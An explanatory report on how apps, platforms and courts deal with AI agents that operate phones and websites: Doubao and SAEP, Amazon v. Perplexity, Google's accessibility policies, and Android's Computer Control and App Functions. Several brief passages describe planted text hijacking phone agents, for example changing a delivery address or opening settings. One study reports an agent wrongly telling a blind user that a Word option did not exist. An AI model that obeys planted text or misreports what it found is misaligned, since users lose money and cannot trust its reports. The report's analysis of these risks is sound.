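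## How apps and websites respond to being operated by an agent

The sixth assumption was that input reflects what the user wants. When a delivery app registers a tap on "Place order", it charges the customer's card, because for most of the smartphone's history a tap like that came from the customer's finger. The tap may now come from an agent that misread the customer's request, and the app's developer may never have agreed to deal with agents.

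### Why one tap looks like another

An Android app runs a button's code when the system reports that a touch landed on the button or that something activated it. The screen reader TalkBack, an agent that uses an accessibility service, and malware can all send the same request to click "Place order" in a delivery app, and the app receives only the click, not the identity of the sender. A tap sent through ADB arrives by another route but runs the same code.

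Developers who want to know whether a person is in control therefore rely on indirect signals:

| Signal | What the app learns | Whom the check may wrongly stop |
|---|---|---|
| Device integrity | Whether the phone runs approved software and the app is unaltered | People who install their own version of Android |
| Accessibility status | Whether an accessibility service is on | People who use a screen reader, voice control or a switch |
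| Debugging status | Whether USB debugging is on | Developers using their own phones by hand |
| Behaviour | Whether taps are unusually fast, regular or precise | People whose assistive software taps for them |

None of these signals identifies who made a particular tap. A phone with a built-in agent can pass an integrity check, because the agent is part of the approved software. USB debugging may be on because the owner is a programmer who forgot to turn it off.

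Checks for active accessibility services are the most likely to harm disabled people. If a bank's app refuses to run while any such service is on, it stops malware and third-party agents, but it also shuts out every customer who uses the TalkBack screen reader. The bank could exempt well-known screen readers, but someone who uses a less common app to control the phone with head movements would still lose access.

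Apps can't reliably identify an agent by its behaviour either. Voice control software may press a button at exactly the same point every time, as a script does. If the app then shows a picture puzzle to check that the user is human, a blind customer may fail it and an agent with a good vision model may pass.

### The first Doubao phone

In December 2025, the Chinese company ByteDance released a preview of Doubao Phone Assistant, an agent that could compare prices, order food and hail a taxi by operating other apps. It ran on the Nubia M153, an engineering prototype. Tens of thousands of the phones were sold, according to *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* (Yan 闫, 2026), an article for the magazine *China Entrepreneur*.

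The assistant has system-level privileges and does not depend on an ordinary accessibility service, so an app that only checks whether such a service is on would probably not detect it. GeekPark (极客公园), in *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026), explains that the assistant can read and operate apps in the background, while ordinary accessibility tools need the app in the foreground.

Users still reported failed logins, crashes and repeated requests to prove they were human in WeChat, the shopping app Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and the ticket seller Damai. A WeChat representative said the company had taken no specific action and that the assistant might have triggered existing security controls, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026). Yan, however, writes that WeChat, Alipay and game companies blocked the assistant. A phone's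 owner would have trouble telling a general fraud check from a deliberate ban, because both can end in a failed login.

ByteDance responded by restricting the assistant in financial apps, competitive games and apps that reward users for activity. Yan writes that about 90% of frequently used apps nevertheless came to support it.

### The Screen Automation Execution Protocol

ByteDance released the consumer version of Doubao Phone Assistant on 14 September 2026, along with the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets developers declare what the assistant may do in their apps. TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026) describes the phone controls as a beta feature. The first phone with this version, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale on 16 September.

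A developer can set permissions by app, page and action. A delivery app could let the assistant search menus and fill a cart but keep it off the payment page. A social media app could let it read posts but not delete them.

According to Yan, software on the phone decides on each request by combining the agent's identity, the system's security rules, the developer's declaration and the user's permission. The system enforces the decision at the points where an action has to pass through it, so the limit does not depend only on the agent's restraint. It also logs the requester, the action, the screen, the rule applied and the result.

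What the assistant may do in an app depends on the developer's answer and the date:

| Developer's answer | During the 30-day notice period | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Open | Open |
| Refuses | Closed | Closed |
| Does not answer | Closed | Opens in stages, according to risk |

The assistant could still operate system apps and ByteDance's own apps during the pause. The pause also affected existing M153 owners, who could no longer have the assistant order food or hail a taxi. Several told a user group that they had lost the habit of doing these things by hand.

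After the notice period, a developer's silence counts as consent. The argument for this rule is that there are millions of phone apps, and an assistant that needed an answer from every developer would work in very few of them. Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software, says in *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (CCTV News (央视新闻), 2026) that a standard declaration makes negotiating easier. The rule is harder on small developers, who may never hear of SAEP. They can still refuse later, and Doubao promises to respond within three working days.

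### A warning in a game the assistant had not touched

Ten days into the notice period, Honor of Kings, a popular game from WeChat's owner, Tencent, warned NaviX Ultra owners of an abnormal "device environment" and logged them out. It also temporarily banned some accounts, citing the use of third-party tools.

ByteDance apologised the next day and said the assistant had not performed any operation in the game. GeekPark reports that journalists later triggered the same controls with screen automation turned off. The cause was still unconfirmed in mid-October. If the journalists' tests are right, the game was reacting to the phone rather than to anything the assistant did, and people who played by hand lost access because of software they were not using.

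### The refusals of 14 October

When the notice period ended on 14 October, ByteDance published the list of apps that had refused. According to GeekPark, the first version had 153 apps, and updates added less widely used ones, bringing the total to 155. Yicai Global counted 151 the next day without explaining the lower figure. It probably used a different version of the list, since it counted 65 Tencent apps and GeekPark counted 66. The list now changes every Wednesday.

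Four companies account for 114 of the 155 refusals: Tencent with 66, Alibaba with 23, the video company Kuaishou with 14 and the delivery company Meituan with 11. The ride-hailing app Didi, China's three largest telecom operators and two big banks also refused, as did rival AI apps such as DeepSeek and Kimi. The assistant cannot order a meal through Meituan or Alibaba's Ele.me, two of China's best-known delivery apps, because both refused. Owners can still use all these apps by hand.

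### What a declaration cannot enforce

CCTV News and Yan both compare SAEP to robots.txt, a file that lists which of a website's pages search engines and other automated programs may fetch. Robots.txt works because large search engines follow it voluntarily. A program that ignores the file can still fetch a disallowed page unless the website blocks the program by other means.

SAEP goes further, because the phone's own system is supposed to block a forbidden action. But this applies only to Doubao's assistant on phones that carry it, and ByteDance wrote the rules, keeps the list and makes the agent. Tencent's refusal doesn't stop an agent on another phone from operating WeChat through ADB, and malware can ignore the list. WeChat therefore still needs its own checks, even though they make mistakes.

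Even when a developer allows an assistant to operate its app, the app's fraud controls may still treat the assistant's taps as an attack. Zheng says platforms often mistake user-authorised agents for malicious cheating tools. He sees SAEP as a way to negotiate before such conflicts happen, but thinks it will need guidance from regulators and responses from other companies to become an industry standard.

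### Security, liability and commercial control

The list does not include developers' reasons, but security is an obvious one. Zhang, Xie and colleagues' test of a fake WeChat page gives companies good reason to keep agents away from their login screens.

GeekPark notes that there is also no clear standard for dividing liability between the agent's maker, the app and the user if an agent makes a fraudulent payment or sends a message to the wrong person. A bank that allows agents may face disputes with customers over payments that its records show they approved.

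App companies also have a commercial reason to block agents. An assistant that goes straight to the cheapest pizza skips the app's advertisements and recommendations, and the assistant's maker gains influence over which restaurant gets the order. Ning (宁, 2026), in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外*, reports on a seminar at Fudan University's law school where two legal practitioners, Jiang Guoqiang and Mei Zhen, said that the real motive for blocking agents was commercial and that security was often just the public explanation.

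The refusals partly support this view. Tencent refused on behalf of its Kugou music app, where a wrong tap can do little damage, while most large state-owned banks had not refused by mid-October. GeekPark observes that companies with large audiences of their own were more likely to refuse, while those more dependent on orders from elsewhere tended to wait or stay open. JD.com, a large online shop, was not on the list. The banks' silence is weak evidence because ByteDance had already restricted the assistant in financial apps, so the banks may have seen no need to act.

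### The dispute over dual authorisation

"Dual authorisation" means that an agent needs permission from the app as well as from the user. Most of the Chinese legal scholars whom Yan and Ning quote oppose it for everyday tasks. Their main argument is that the agent is the user's tool, so a customer who may compare prices by hand may also have software do it without the shop's approval. Qu Ran of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences adds that a consumer's right to choose covers comparing and selecting products as well as the final purchase. Wu Peicheng of Zhejiang University warns that requiring a second permission would make agents more expensive to develop.

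Even opponents of dual authorisation accept some exceptions. Speakers at the Fudan seminar broadly agreed that payments and other sensitive actions may need an extra safeguard. One speaker proposed an exception for public safety and major personal or property interests. Li Shigang, a Fudan law professor, replied that a vague exception would make transactions less certain.

Chi Cheng, a lawyer at King & Wood Mallesons, would have courts judge cases where an agent gets around a platform's block by weighing the benefit to users, the effect on competition and whether a milder technical solution exists. He rejected the views that getting around a block is always illegal and that whatever the user wants is legitimate. Under his approach, agents could look up information and book tickets, while users would carry out or separately confirm anything that disposes of their assets.

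None of the speakers Ning names worked for any of the large platforms that refused, so their near-consensus may be a poor guide to how a court would decide. Dual authorisation is also less new than its opponents suggest, because Android's security model already calls for the app developer's consent. SAEP keeps that requirement but assumes consent when the developer says nothing, so ByteDance has given app companies a veto that most of these scholars oppose.

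The argument that an agent is its user's tool is strongest when the agent does what the user asked. Huang Yinxu of Renmin University says the user is in principle responsible for the consequences as long as the agent carried out the instructions accurately. If planted text has changed the delivery address, the agent has not followed its instructions accurately, and calling it a tool does not settle whether the customer, the restaurant or the agent's maker should pay for the lost pizza.

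Zhai Wei of East China University of Political Science and Law said that a dominant platform risks breaking China's Anti-Monopoly Law if it shuts out third-party agents without good reason. The European Union's rules, covered in a later section, specify in advance what access such platforms must give.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

An American appeals court has considered whether an agent is the user's tool under a law against hacking. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store.

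Browsers send websites a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software. Websites can easily block an agent that identifies itself honestly, which gives its maker a reason to conceal what it is. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, partly over this lack of disclosure.

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. A 2016 ruling by the same appeals court, in a case between Facebook and Power Ventures, supported Amazon's position. The court held that a platform could revoke a third party's access even when users had willingly shared their passwords, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains.

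In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant out of the store during the lawsuit. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused the injunction before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### How Comet's design decided the appeal

The result depended on which computer contacts Amazon. In a court filing supporting Perplexity, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection*, McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) divide Comet into three parts. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon. The Assistant works inside the browser and examines the displayed page. Perplexity's servers receive the user's instructions and information about the page, and determine the next step. Only the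 browser communicates with Amazon, and the user's Amazon password stays on the user's device.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Perplexity compared its Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than display a page, and that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper.

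On 4 August 2026, three judges threw out the injunction without deciding which comparison was better. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person or a company. They wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity is a company and so could break the law, but its servers never contacted Amazon's. The judges concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

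The judges found that the Power Ventures case did not settle the matter, because the court there focused on authorisation and assumed that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers. They also noted that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, because the California law also applies to the person who causes the access.

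Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case, according to Yona (2026), a legal writer for FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest bid to block Perplexity. The August ruling therefore stands, and the Assistant can keep shopping on Amazon while the lawsuit continues in the district court.

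### What Amazon can still do

The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws for the Assistant's actions, for example if the Assistant bought the wrong thing. Ropes & Gray warns that a different design might lead to a different result. An agent that runs its browser on its maker's servers would contact Amazon directly, so its maker would have a weaker defence than Perplexity had.

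Amazon can also enforce its terms of service, as LinkedIn did against the data company hiQ. In 2022, hiQ won an appeal over whether collecting public LinkedIn profiles broke the CFAA, but the district court then found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Terms of service bind customers too. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, published McCarthy's article on his blog and asks in a comment there whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users, since the court decided that they are the ones who access the site. The judges noted in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate its users' access through its terms. A customer may therefore be held responsible if their agent breaks those terms, even on a page the customer never saw.

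## Restrictions on accessibility services and their cost to disabled users

An app company can keep agents out of its own app, but Google can restrict them on many phones at once because it runs the Google Play store and develops Android. Since 2017, Google has repeatedly tried to limit which apps may use accessibility services. This is difficult because disabled people depend on the same functions that agents and malware use, and some disabled people may want an agent too.

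### The warning of 2017

In November 2017, Google emailed developers whose apps requested the accessibility permission. They had 30 days to explain to users how their app used the permission to help disabled people, drop the permission, or withdraw the app. Otherwise, Google might remove the app from its store. Wccftech's *Google To Discard Apps That Use Accessibility Services* reproduces the email sent to the developer of a small battery-saving app.

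The warning also threatened well-known apps, including the password manager LastPass and Action Launcher, which replaces a phone's home screen, according to Android Authority's *Google Play may lose some popular apps* (2017). Tasker, which runs actions that users set up in advance, also relied on the permission. LastPass said its users would see no immediate effect and that it was working with Google on a solution, according to SiliconANGLE (2017).

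Google had good reason to worry about security. Android Central's *Accessibility Services* describes an attack in which malicious apps drew false images and buttons over the real screen to steal information or lock people out of their phones. Android Oreo, released that year, also let password managers fill in passwords through an Autofill interface instead of an accessibility service. People with older versions of Android did not have this interface, and Tasker was probably harder to accommodate because its users automated so many different things.

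Some critics objected to judging apps by whether they served disabled people. The blog post *Google’s Extremely Shortsighted and Bizarre New Restrictions on Accessibility Services* (2017) complained that Google's warning did not define "disabilities". A later post on the same blog, *Google Wisely Pauses Move to Impose Accessibility Restrictions*, argued for judging apps by whether they use accessibility functions honestly.

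In December 2017, Google paused the 30-day notice while it evaluated "responsible and innovative uses" of accessibility services, and asked developers to describe such uses, according to the email published by Android Police (2017). Meanwhile, apps that used the permission for purposes other than accessibility had to tell users why they needed each capability. In March 2026, heise online wrote that Google still did not appear to have carried out its 2017 threat.

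### Which apps count as accessibility tools

Google tried again to restrict accessibility services in 2021. XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service* explains that by then developers had alternatives for many of the features they had built on these services. This time Google still allowed uses other than helping disabled people, but from 3 November, developers of apps built for Android 12 had to declare how they used the services and get Google's approval.

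Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, the guidance page for developers, separates accessibility tools from all other apps. Developers identify a tool with a setting called isAccessibilityTool, which they may turn on only if the app's primary purpose is to support disabled people. Google lists these kinds of app:

- screen readers, for people with visual impairments
- switch-based input systems, for people with motor impairments
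- voice-based input systems, also for people with motor impairments
- Braille-based systems, for people with both visual and hearing impairments
- tools for people with other disabilities, such as cognitive impairments, or with several disabilities.

Antivirus software, automation tools, assistants, monitoring apps, cleaners, password managers and launchers do not count.

Developers of accessibility tools must tell Google which disabilities their app serves and provide a video of the app in use. Developers of other apps must declare what personal data they collect through the interface. They must also show users a separate notice about this data during normal use of the app, and users must actively agree to it.

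Accessibility tools do not need this notice. The exemption is reasonable for a screen reader, whose user already knows that it reads the screen, but less so for an agent that sends the screen to a model on a remote server, even if the agent is designed for blind people. Google's general rules on user data still apply to such an agent, but its users may get less warning than users of an ordinary automation app.

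### The ban on apps that plan their own actions

On 30 October 2025, Google announced an update to its accessibility policy, with a deadline of 28 January 2026. According to its *Preview* of the new text, developers cannot request the interface for "an app that autonomously initiates, plans, and executes actions or decisions". Google presented this as a clarification of existing rules. Its April 2026 preview used the same wording. Google's *Policy Deadlines*, which includes changes announced as late as 29 October 2026, lists no newer change to the accessibility rules.

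The guidance page still allows automation that follows "a static, human-defined script", and gives the example of an app that performs action Y whenever trigger X occurs. A person can read that script to learn what the app will do, but neither the developer nor the user of an agent can list the agent's steps in advance.

Three cases show how this works.

Google's policy allows an app to silence a phone at 11 p.m. if the user set that rule, because the app is only following a person's instructions. But the app probably should not use an accessibility service to do this, because Google requires developers to use a narrower interface where possible, and Android has a separate permission for controlling Do Not Disturb.

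Another user asks an agent to book a taxi to the station. The agent opens a taxi app, compares the available cars, picks one and confirms the ride. Google almost certainly means to prohibit agent apps like this one, but it would allow a fixed script that pressed the same buttons. A script is easier to predict than an agent but not always safer, because it could confirm a ride at three times the usual price if nobody had written a rule about prices.

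A blind user could have the taxi booked by an agent designed for blind people, but not by a general-purpose agent. The guidance page states that verified accessibility tools "may use the Accessibility API for autonomous functionality" if it serves the app's core purpose of assisting disabled people. Google excludes from this exception a voice-activated assistant that is made for everyone but sometimes helps people with motor impairments.

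Classifying apps this way means disabled people do not have to prove their disability to Google. But a blind person who prefers the same agent her sighted friends use gets no exception.

### Where the policy is unclear

Developers may have trouble applying the policy in several situations:

- **Agents for disabled people.** The exemption is on the guidance page, but the policy itself has no exemption beside the ban. Google says the full policy takes precedence over its summaries, without mentioning the guidance page. The policy does refer developers to that page for guidance on prohibited uses, so Google probably intends the exemption to apply.
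- **Agents that act only on request.** Someone who asks for a taxi has initiated the task, so a developer could argue that the agent only plans and executes it. But the agent initiates each tap, and Google's contrast with fixed scripts suggests that it wants to prohibit such agents anyway.
- **Scripts written by a model.** A language model could write a fixed routine for the user to read and approve. The app would then behave predictably, but Google does not say whether such a script counts as "human-defined".
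- **Agents split into two programs.** Mobilerun's Portal app reads the screen and carries out taps, while a model elsewhere makes the decisions. The guidance covers any use that "enables an app" to act autonomously, which may or may not include an app that only relays decisions.

The first of these matters most to disabled people, because a company is less likely to build an agent for them if Google might reject it.

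### The case for the ban

Google argues that apps acting autonomously can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls, and deceive users by acting without their knowledge or consent. Banking malware does all of this through accessibility services. But the policy separately prohibits each of these abuses, so the ban on planning mainly adds a restriction on agents that do what their users asked.

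A better argument for the ban is that Google cannot easily review an agent. A reviewer can get a fair idea of what an app with a fixed rule will do on a customer's phone by watching a video of it, but can learn little from a video of an agent booking one taxi about what the agent will do after reading a malicious message. In tests by Deivasigamani and colleagues, planted text often sent phone agents into the settings during unrelated tasks. A mistake that begins in a taxi app can also spread to the user's messages or bank account.

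Judging apps by their behaviour, as the critics of 2017 wanted, is also difficult. Huang and colleagues found that malware and apps for disabled people use much the same accessibility functions. Google is nevertheless adding some checks of this kind. *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes warnings about apps that use the accessibility permission to keep imperceptible content on the screen. Google also plans to monitor Android 17 phones for suspicious patterns, with protections arriving in the second half of the year. These checks could catch malware with a false label, but a legitimate agent misled by planted text may not look suspicious.

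The ban would be easier to defend if Google opened Computer Control, Android's framework for screen automation, to every agent developer.

### What Android 17 changes

Advanced Protection, an optional mode introduced with Android 16, turns on Android's strongest security features with one switch. It is mainly for people at high risk of attack. On Android 17, it also blocks accessibility services from apps that are not accessibility tools.

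Android Authority's *Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps* (2026) found the restriction in an early test version in February. The site's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps that misuse accessibility* describes a later test on a Pixel 9a. With Advanced Protection on, the tester could not grant the accessibility permission to dynamicSpot, an app that shows notifications in a floating pop-up. Android also revokes the permission for apps that already have it. On a Pixel 10 Pro running stable Android 16, dynamicSpot still worked with Advanced Protection on.

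Google released the stable version of Android 17 for the Pixel 6 and later Pixel phones on 16 June 2026, according to Android Authority's *Android 17 stable is officially rolling out to Google Pixels* (2026). Google's 2026 security announcement lists the restriction among Android 17's features, and its help page, *Improve device security with Advanced Protection for Android*, lists it among the mode's current protections. The hands-on test was of the beta, so the evidence that the final release includes the restriction is Google's documentation.

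To qualify for the exception, apps must be "labeled" as accessibility tools according to the announcement, but "verified" according to the help page. Developers set this label in their own apps. Google can check the label when reviewing an app for Google Play, but neither document explains how Android would verify an app from another source.

The label is useful to criminals because it lets a service keep its access under Advanced Protection and read the parts of a screen that developers have hidden from other services with accessibilityDataSensitive. Advanced Protection reduces the risk of false labels by blocking the installation of apps from unknown sources. It also blocks updates to such apps already on the phone, but the help page does not mention removing them.

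Google Play's policy and Advanced Protection affect apps differently:

| App that uses an accessibility service | Google Play's policy | Advanced Protection on Android 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen reader | Allows it | Keeps its access |
| Agent designed for blind people | Allows it, according to the guidance page | Keeps its access if Android accepts it as an accessibility tool |
| Automation app that follows fixed rules | Allows it, with a declaration and the user's agreement | Loses its access |
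| Password manager | Allows it, with a declaration and the user's agreement | Loses its access |
| General-purpose agent | Prohibits it | Loses its access |

Password managers can still use Autofill. heise online notes that some, such as Bitwarden, also use accessibility services to find form fields, and this would stop working. Tasker and similar apps lose any function that depends on the permission.

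Some disabled people may lose out as well. Someone with limited hand movement might use an automation app to replace a long series of taps with one. Although this person uses the app as an accessibility tool, it does not qualify as one because most of its users are not disabled. Advanced Protection does not allow exceptions for individual apps, so they would have to turn off the whole mode to keep using it. A disabled journalist or activist at risk of attack could face a difficult choice between the app and the protection.

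### Who the restrictions do not reach

Google Play's policy does not apply to apps that people install from elsewhere, such as a website or another store, and Google cannot enforce it by removing those apps from Google Play. Mobilerun's setup command, for example, installs Portal from the user's computer. Agents that work only through ADB don't need an accessibility service.

Google now imposes some requirements on apps from outside its store. Since 30 September 2026, according to Google, apps from participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand must come from a verified developer to be installed on certified Android phones. The rule makes it easier to find out who made a malicious app, but it does not limit how an app uses accessibility services.

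The Android 17 restriction covers apps from any source, but only for people who have a phone with Android 17 and turn on Advanced Protection. According to Thurrott's *Google Releases Android 17* (2026), Google plans to bring the update to other eligible devices throughout 2026, after Pixels.

Google also planned to let organisations turn on Advanced Protection for the phones they manage, so some people may not make the choice themselves. An employer that turns it on should first check whether any disabled employees depend on an app without the label.

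The people most likely to be deceived by banking malware probably don't look for an advanced security mode. Their main protections are still the warning before an accessibility service starts, Google's malware scanning, and the safeguards in their banking apps.

### Agents as assistive technology

Disability organisations have so far paid more attention to other uses of AI. The National Federation of the Blind (2026), a US membership organisation, passed 16 resolutions at its July convention. Two of their titles mention AI, one in job screening and the other in tools for writing software. None mentions phone agents or Google's accessibility policy. The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 people in 2025, including 1,070 with disabilities. Its report on AI assistive technology covers image descriptions, captions and speech aids.

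One of the Federation's resolutions describes a similar conflict between security and access. In November 2024, Meta closed a simple mobile version of Facebook, citing unspecified security reasons. Many blind people had found that version easy to use with a screen reader, and the Federation says the alternatives are inadequate. It wants Meta to substantially rebuild the website with accessibility as a priority. Google's restrictions don't affect screen readers, but they too could take away tools that blind people have chosen.

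The best evidence on what blind people want from agents comes from a small study on desktop computers. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, gave eight blind people an agent called OLLA for three weeks. OLLA let them give commands and follow its actions with a screen reader. The participants used it for their own work in 12 applications, including Word and Excel, and issued 1,258 commands.

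With OpenAI's GPT-5, the agent completed 52.5% of the commands and made some progress on another 34%. It did well on direct requests, such as changing a font, but worse when it had to find a hidden menu or keep track of several conditions. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, so the agent would probably do better with a current one.

Some of the failures would have been especially hard for a blind person to notice. When one participant asked for custom margins in Word, the agent wrongly reported that there was no such option. Unable to check the menu at a glance, a blind person might have to go through it item by item or take the agent's word for it.

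Some participants avoided using the agent for banking, passwords or personal documents. Besides automating tasks, they hoped an agent could explain an unfamiliar screen, help them recover from errors and teach them to use an application. This suggests that an agent that completes a task correctly but silently may not meet a blind user's needs.

An agent can also make choices that its user would have preferred to make themselves. *Morae* (2025) reports on a one-week field study in which four blind and low-vision people used a browser agent. In an example from the paper, a user asked the agent to add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to a shopping cart, and it did not ask which of several available products the user preferred. A sighted shopper might have seen the other options and stepped in. The paper proposes an agent that pauses for such choices.

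In *Position*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026) draw on 778 examples of tasks in which blind and visually impaired people needed help. They argue that most agents are designed for sighted people, who can easily check results and tolerate some trial and error. In their view, larger models and later interface changes will not solve this, so developers have to design for accessibility from the start.

Their argument partly supports Google's distinction between accessibility tools and general assistants. A taxi agent designed for blind people could read out the price, the pickup point and the car's registration number before confirming the ride, and ask about anything the user had not specified. But the distinction helps blind people only if someone builds such an agent. OLLA is a research prototype for Windows, and Google would have to accept an Android version as an accessibility tool before allowing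 it on Google Play.

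## Interfaces built for agents, and who may use them

Android now has two interfaces made for agents. Computer Control lets an assistant operate an app through its screen, and App Functions lets an assistant have an app carry out a named action. Both enforce some limits that ADB and accessibility services leave to the agent's own code. But an assistant downloaded from Google Play cannot use Computer Control, and Google Play also bans general-purpose agents from acting autonomously through accessibility services. In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to open the new interfaces to rivals, and Google has challenged the order in court.

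### A Computer Control session, step by step

Suppose someone asks a built-in assistant to order a pizza. Android Developers documents most of the session that follows, and utzcoz's independent analysis of Android's source code adds details such as how a session ends.

1. The assistant requests a session and names the apps it wants to operate, up to six. It needs a privileged permission that Android reserves for preinstalled assistants, so the user cannot give it to one they downloaded.
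2. Android shows a dialog that asks whether the assistant may automate the delivery app. The user can allow it, always allow it or refuse.
3. Android checks that the phone is unlocked and creates a virtual display, a second screen that exists only in software. This display has its own virtual touchscreen and keyboard.
4. The assistant opens the delivery app on the virtual display, takes a screenshot, chooses an action, and taps, swipes or types. Android signals when the display has settled, and the cycle repeats.
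5. The assistant can hand the app to the user, for example to confirm the order. The user can also take over without waiting for the assistant to ask.
6. The session ends when the assistant closes it, when the assistant's own process stops, or when Android terminates it.

The assistant works in the approved apps one after another. A user could approve a calendar, a messaging app and a delivery app together, and the assistant could check who is coming to dinner, read what they want to eat and order the food.

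Android Developers gives a limit of one active session at a time, while utzcoz found a limit of five in the code. The two limits may apply to different versions of the framework, so an assistant's developer should probably plan for only one session at a time.

Android waits two to three seconds after each input, depending on its type, before treating the display as settled. An assistant would spend about 16 to 24 seconds waiting during an eight-step task, which matters little if the user is doing something else.

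The assistant works on a virtual display, off the user's screen, but it still has access to the user's accounts. The delivery app opens with its existing data, including the user's login and saved address. This makes Computer Control more convenient than a separate browser profile or Windows account, but a mistake affects the user's real account.

A session cannot start while the phone is locked. The code has a setting that keeps the virtual display unlocked, so a task may be able to continue after the phone locks.

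### What the user can see and stop

Gemini offers a live view of the virtual display. According to Google's help page, the user can open this view from the chat or a notification, and can take control or stop the task at any time. The user can also choose whether Gemini may always use screen automation, must ask every time or may never use it.

In May 2026, Google's *Android's Agentic Future* described a notification chip that stays at the top of the screen while Gemini is automating an app and that the user cannot dismiss. Google planned to add a setting later that year for turning automation on for specific apps. It also planned for Android's Privacy Dashboard to list which AI assistants had been active in the previous 24 hours and which apps they had used. Such a list could reveal that an assistant had opened a banking app during a pizza order, but not that it had typed the wrong address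 in the delivery app.

Google states that Gemini can access only the apps the user allows. According to utzcoz, how strictly Android enforces this depends on which of two modes the session uses. In strict mode, only the apps named in the request can open on the virtual display. In an older mode, any app can open there except the system component that shows permission dialogs. This stops an assistant from approving new permissions for itself, but only the assistant's own code would keep it from moving from a delivery app to the user's email.

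Android also tracks which apps an assistant is operating and intercepts attempts to open them, probably to prevent the user and the assistant from working in the same app at once.

### What app developers can refuse

The developer of a delivery app does not have to do anything to make it work with Computer Control. Android Developers states that an assistant can operate the app once the user has given permission, and describes no way for the app's developer to opt out. An assistant's maker may limit which apps the assistant automates. Gemini works only in select apps, so in practice Google has more say than the delivery company over whether Gemini can operate the app.

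Computer Control therefore has the consent of the user and the platform, but not of the app developer, whose consent is the third in Android's security model. ByteDance's SAEP, by contrast, lets developers block the Doubao assistant from an app or a single page.

Developers can still use indirect defences, such as asking for a fingerprint before a payment, but a device integrity check would not reveal a built-in assistant.

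### App Functions: asking for an action by name

With App Functions, the developer of an app decides which actions to offer and writes the code that carries them out. A delivery app could describe one of its functions like this (the example is invented and simplified):

```
Function: add to cart
  restaurant    text       required
  item          text       required
  size          small, medium or large
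  quantity      number
Returns: the contents of the cart and the total price
```

The assistant fills in four values and gets the new total back. It does not have to find the right pizza on a menu, close an advertisement or work out which icon means "large".

utzcoz explains what happens in between. When the user installs the delivery app, Android adds the app's functions to an index on the phone, which the assistant can search. When the assistant requests a function, Android checks that the assistant is the app it claims to be, that it has permission to use the delivery app's functions, and that this function is switched on. On a phone that an employer manages, Android also checks the employer's policy. It then passes the request to the delivery app, which runs its own code and returns the result.

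Gemini already uses a function in Samsung's Gallery app. On a Galaxy S26, a user can ask Gemini for pictures of their cat, and Gemini gets them from Gallery and shows them in its own window.

Android lets only agents on a list use App Functions, and the list identifies each agent by its name and signing certificate. Android also records permission separately for each pair of agent and app, so a user could let an assistant use a delivery app but not a photo gallery. The user's choice takes priority over permissions from other sources. But a phone can come with some pairs already approved, so the user may never be asked about them.

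The delivery app also receives the name and signature of the agent that made the request, which it would not get from a tap. The delivery company could therefore accept orders from assistants it knows and ask the customer to confirm any others.

Android keeps a record of each call for seven days, including which agent called which app and when. The record can also show whether the user had just made the request or had scheduled it earlier, but the agent supplies that detail, so it is accurate only if the agent reports it correctly.

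### WebMCP: the same idea for websites

A website can offer named actions too. WebMCP is a proposed web standard that lets a page describe functions, called tools, to an agent in the browser. Its name comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP). utzcoz compares App Functions to WebMCP but notes that App Functions runs entirely on the device.

On a restaurant's website, a tool could accept the type, size and number of pizzas, and the page's own code would add the order to the cart. The restaurant can then redesign the page without breaking the agent, as long as the tool keeps working.

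The page runs in the customer's browser, so it can use the customer's existing login without giving the agent the session cookie. But this protects the cookie only if the agent doesn't also have a CDP connection. An agent that uses WebMCP on some websites and CDP on the others still has CDP's broader access.

### Coverage, precision and the app's consent

| | Computer Control | App Functions | WebMCP |
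|---|---|---|---|
| **What it can work with** | In principle, any installed app | Apps whose developers have written functions | Pages whose developers have written tools |
| **What the agent sends** | A tap at a position, a swipe or text | A named action with labelled values | A named action with labelled values |
| **Whether the developer can refuse** | Android documents no way to refuse | Yes, by not offering the action | Yes, by not offering the action |
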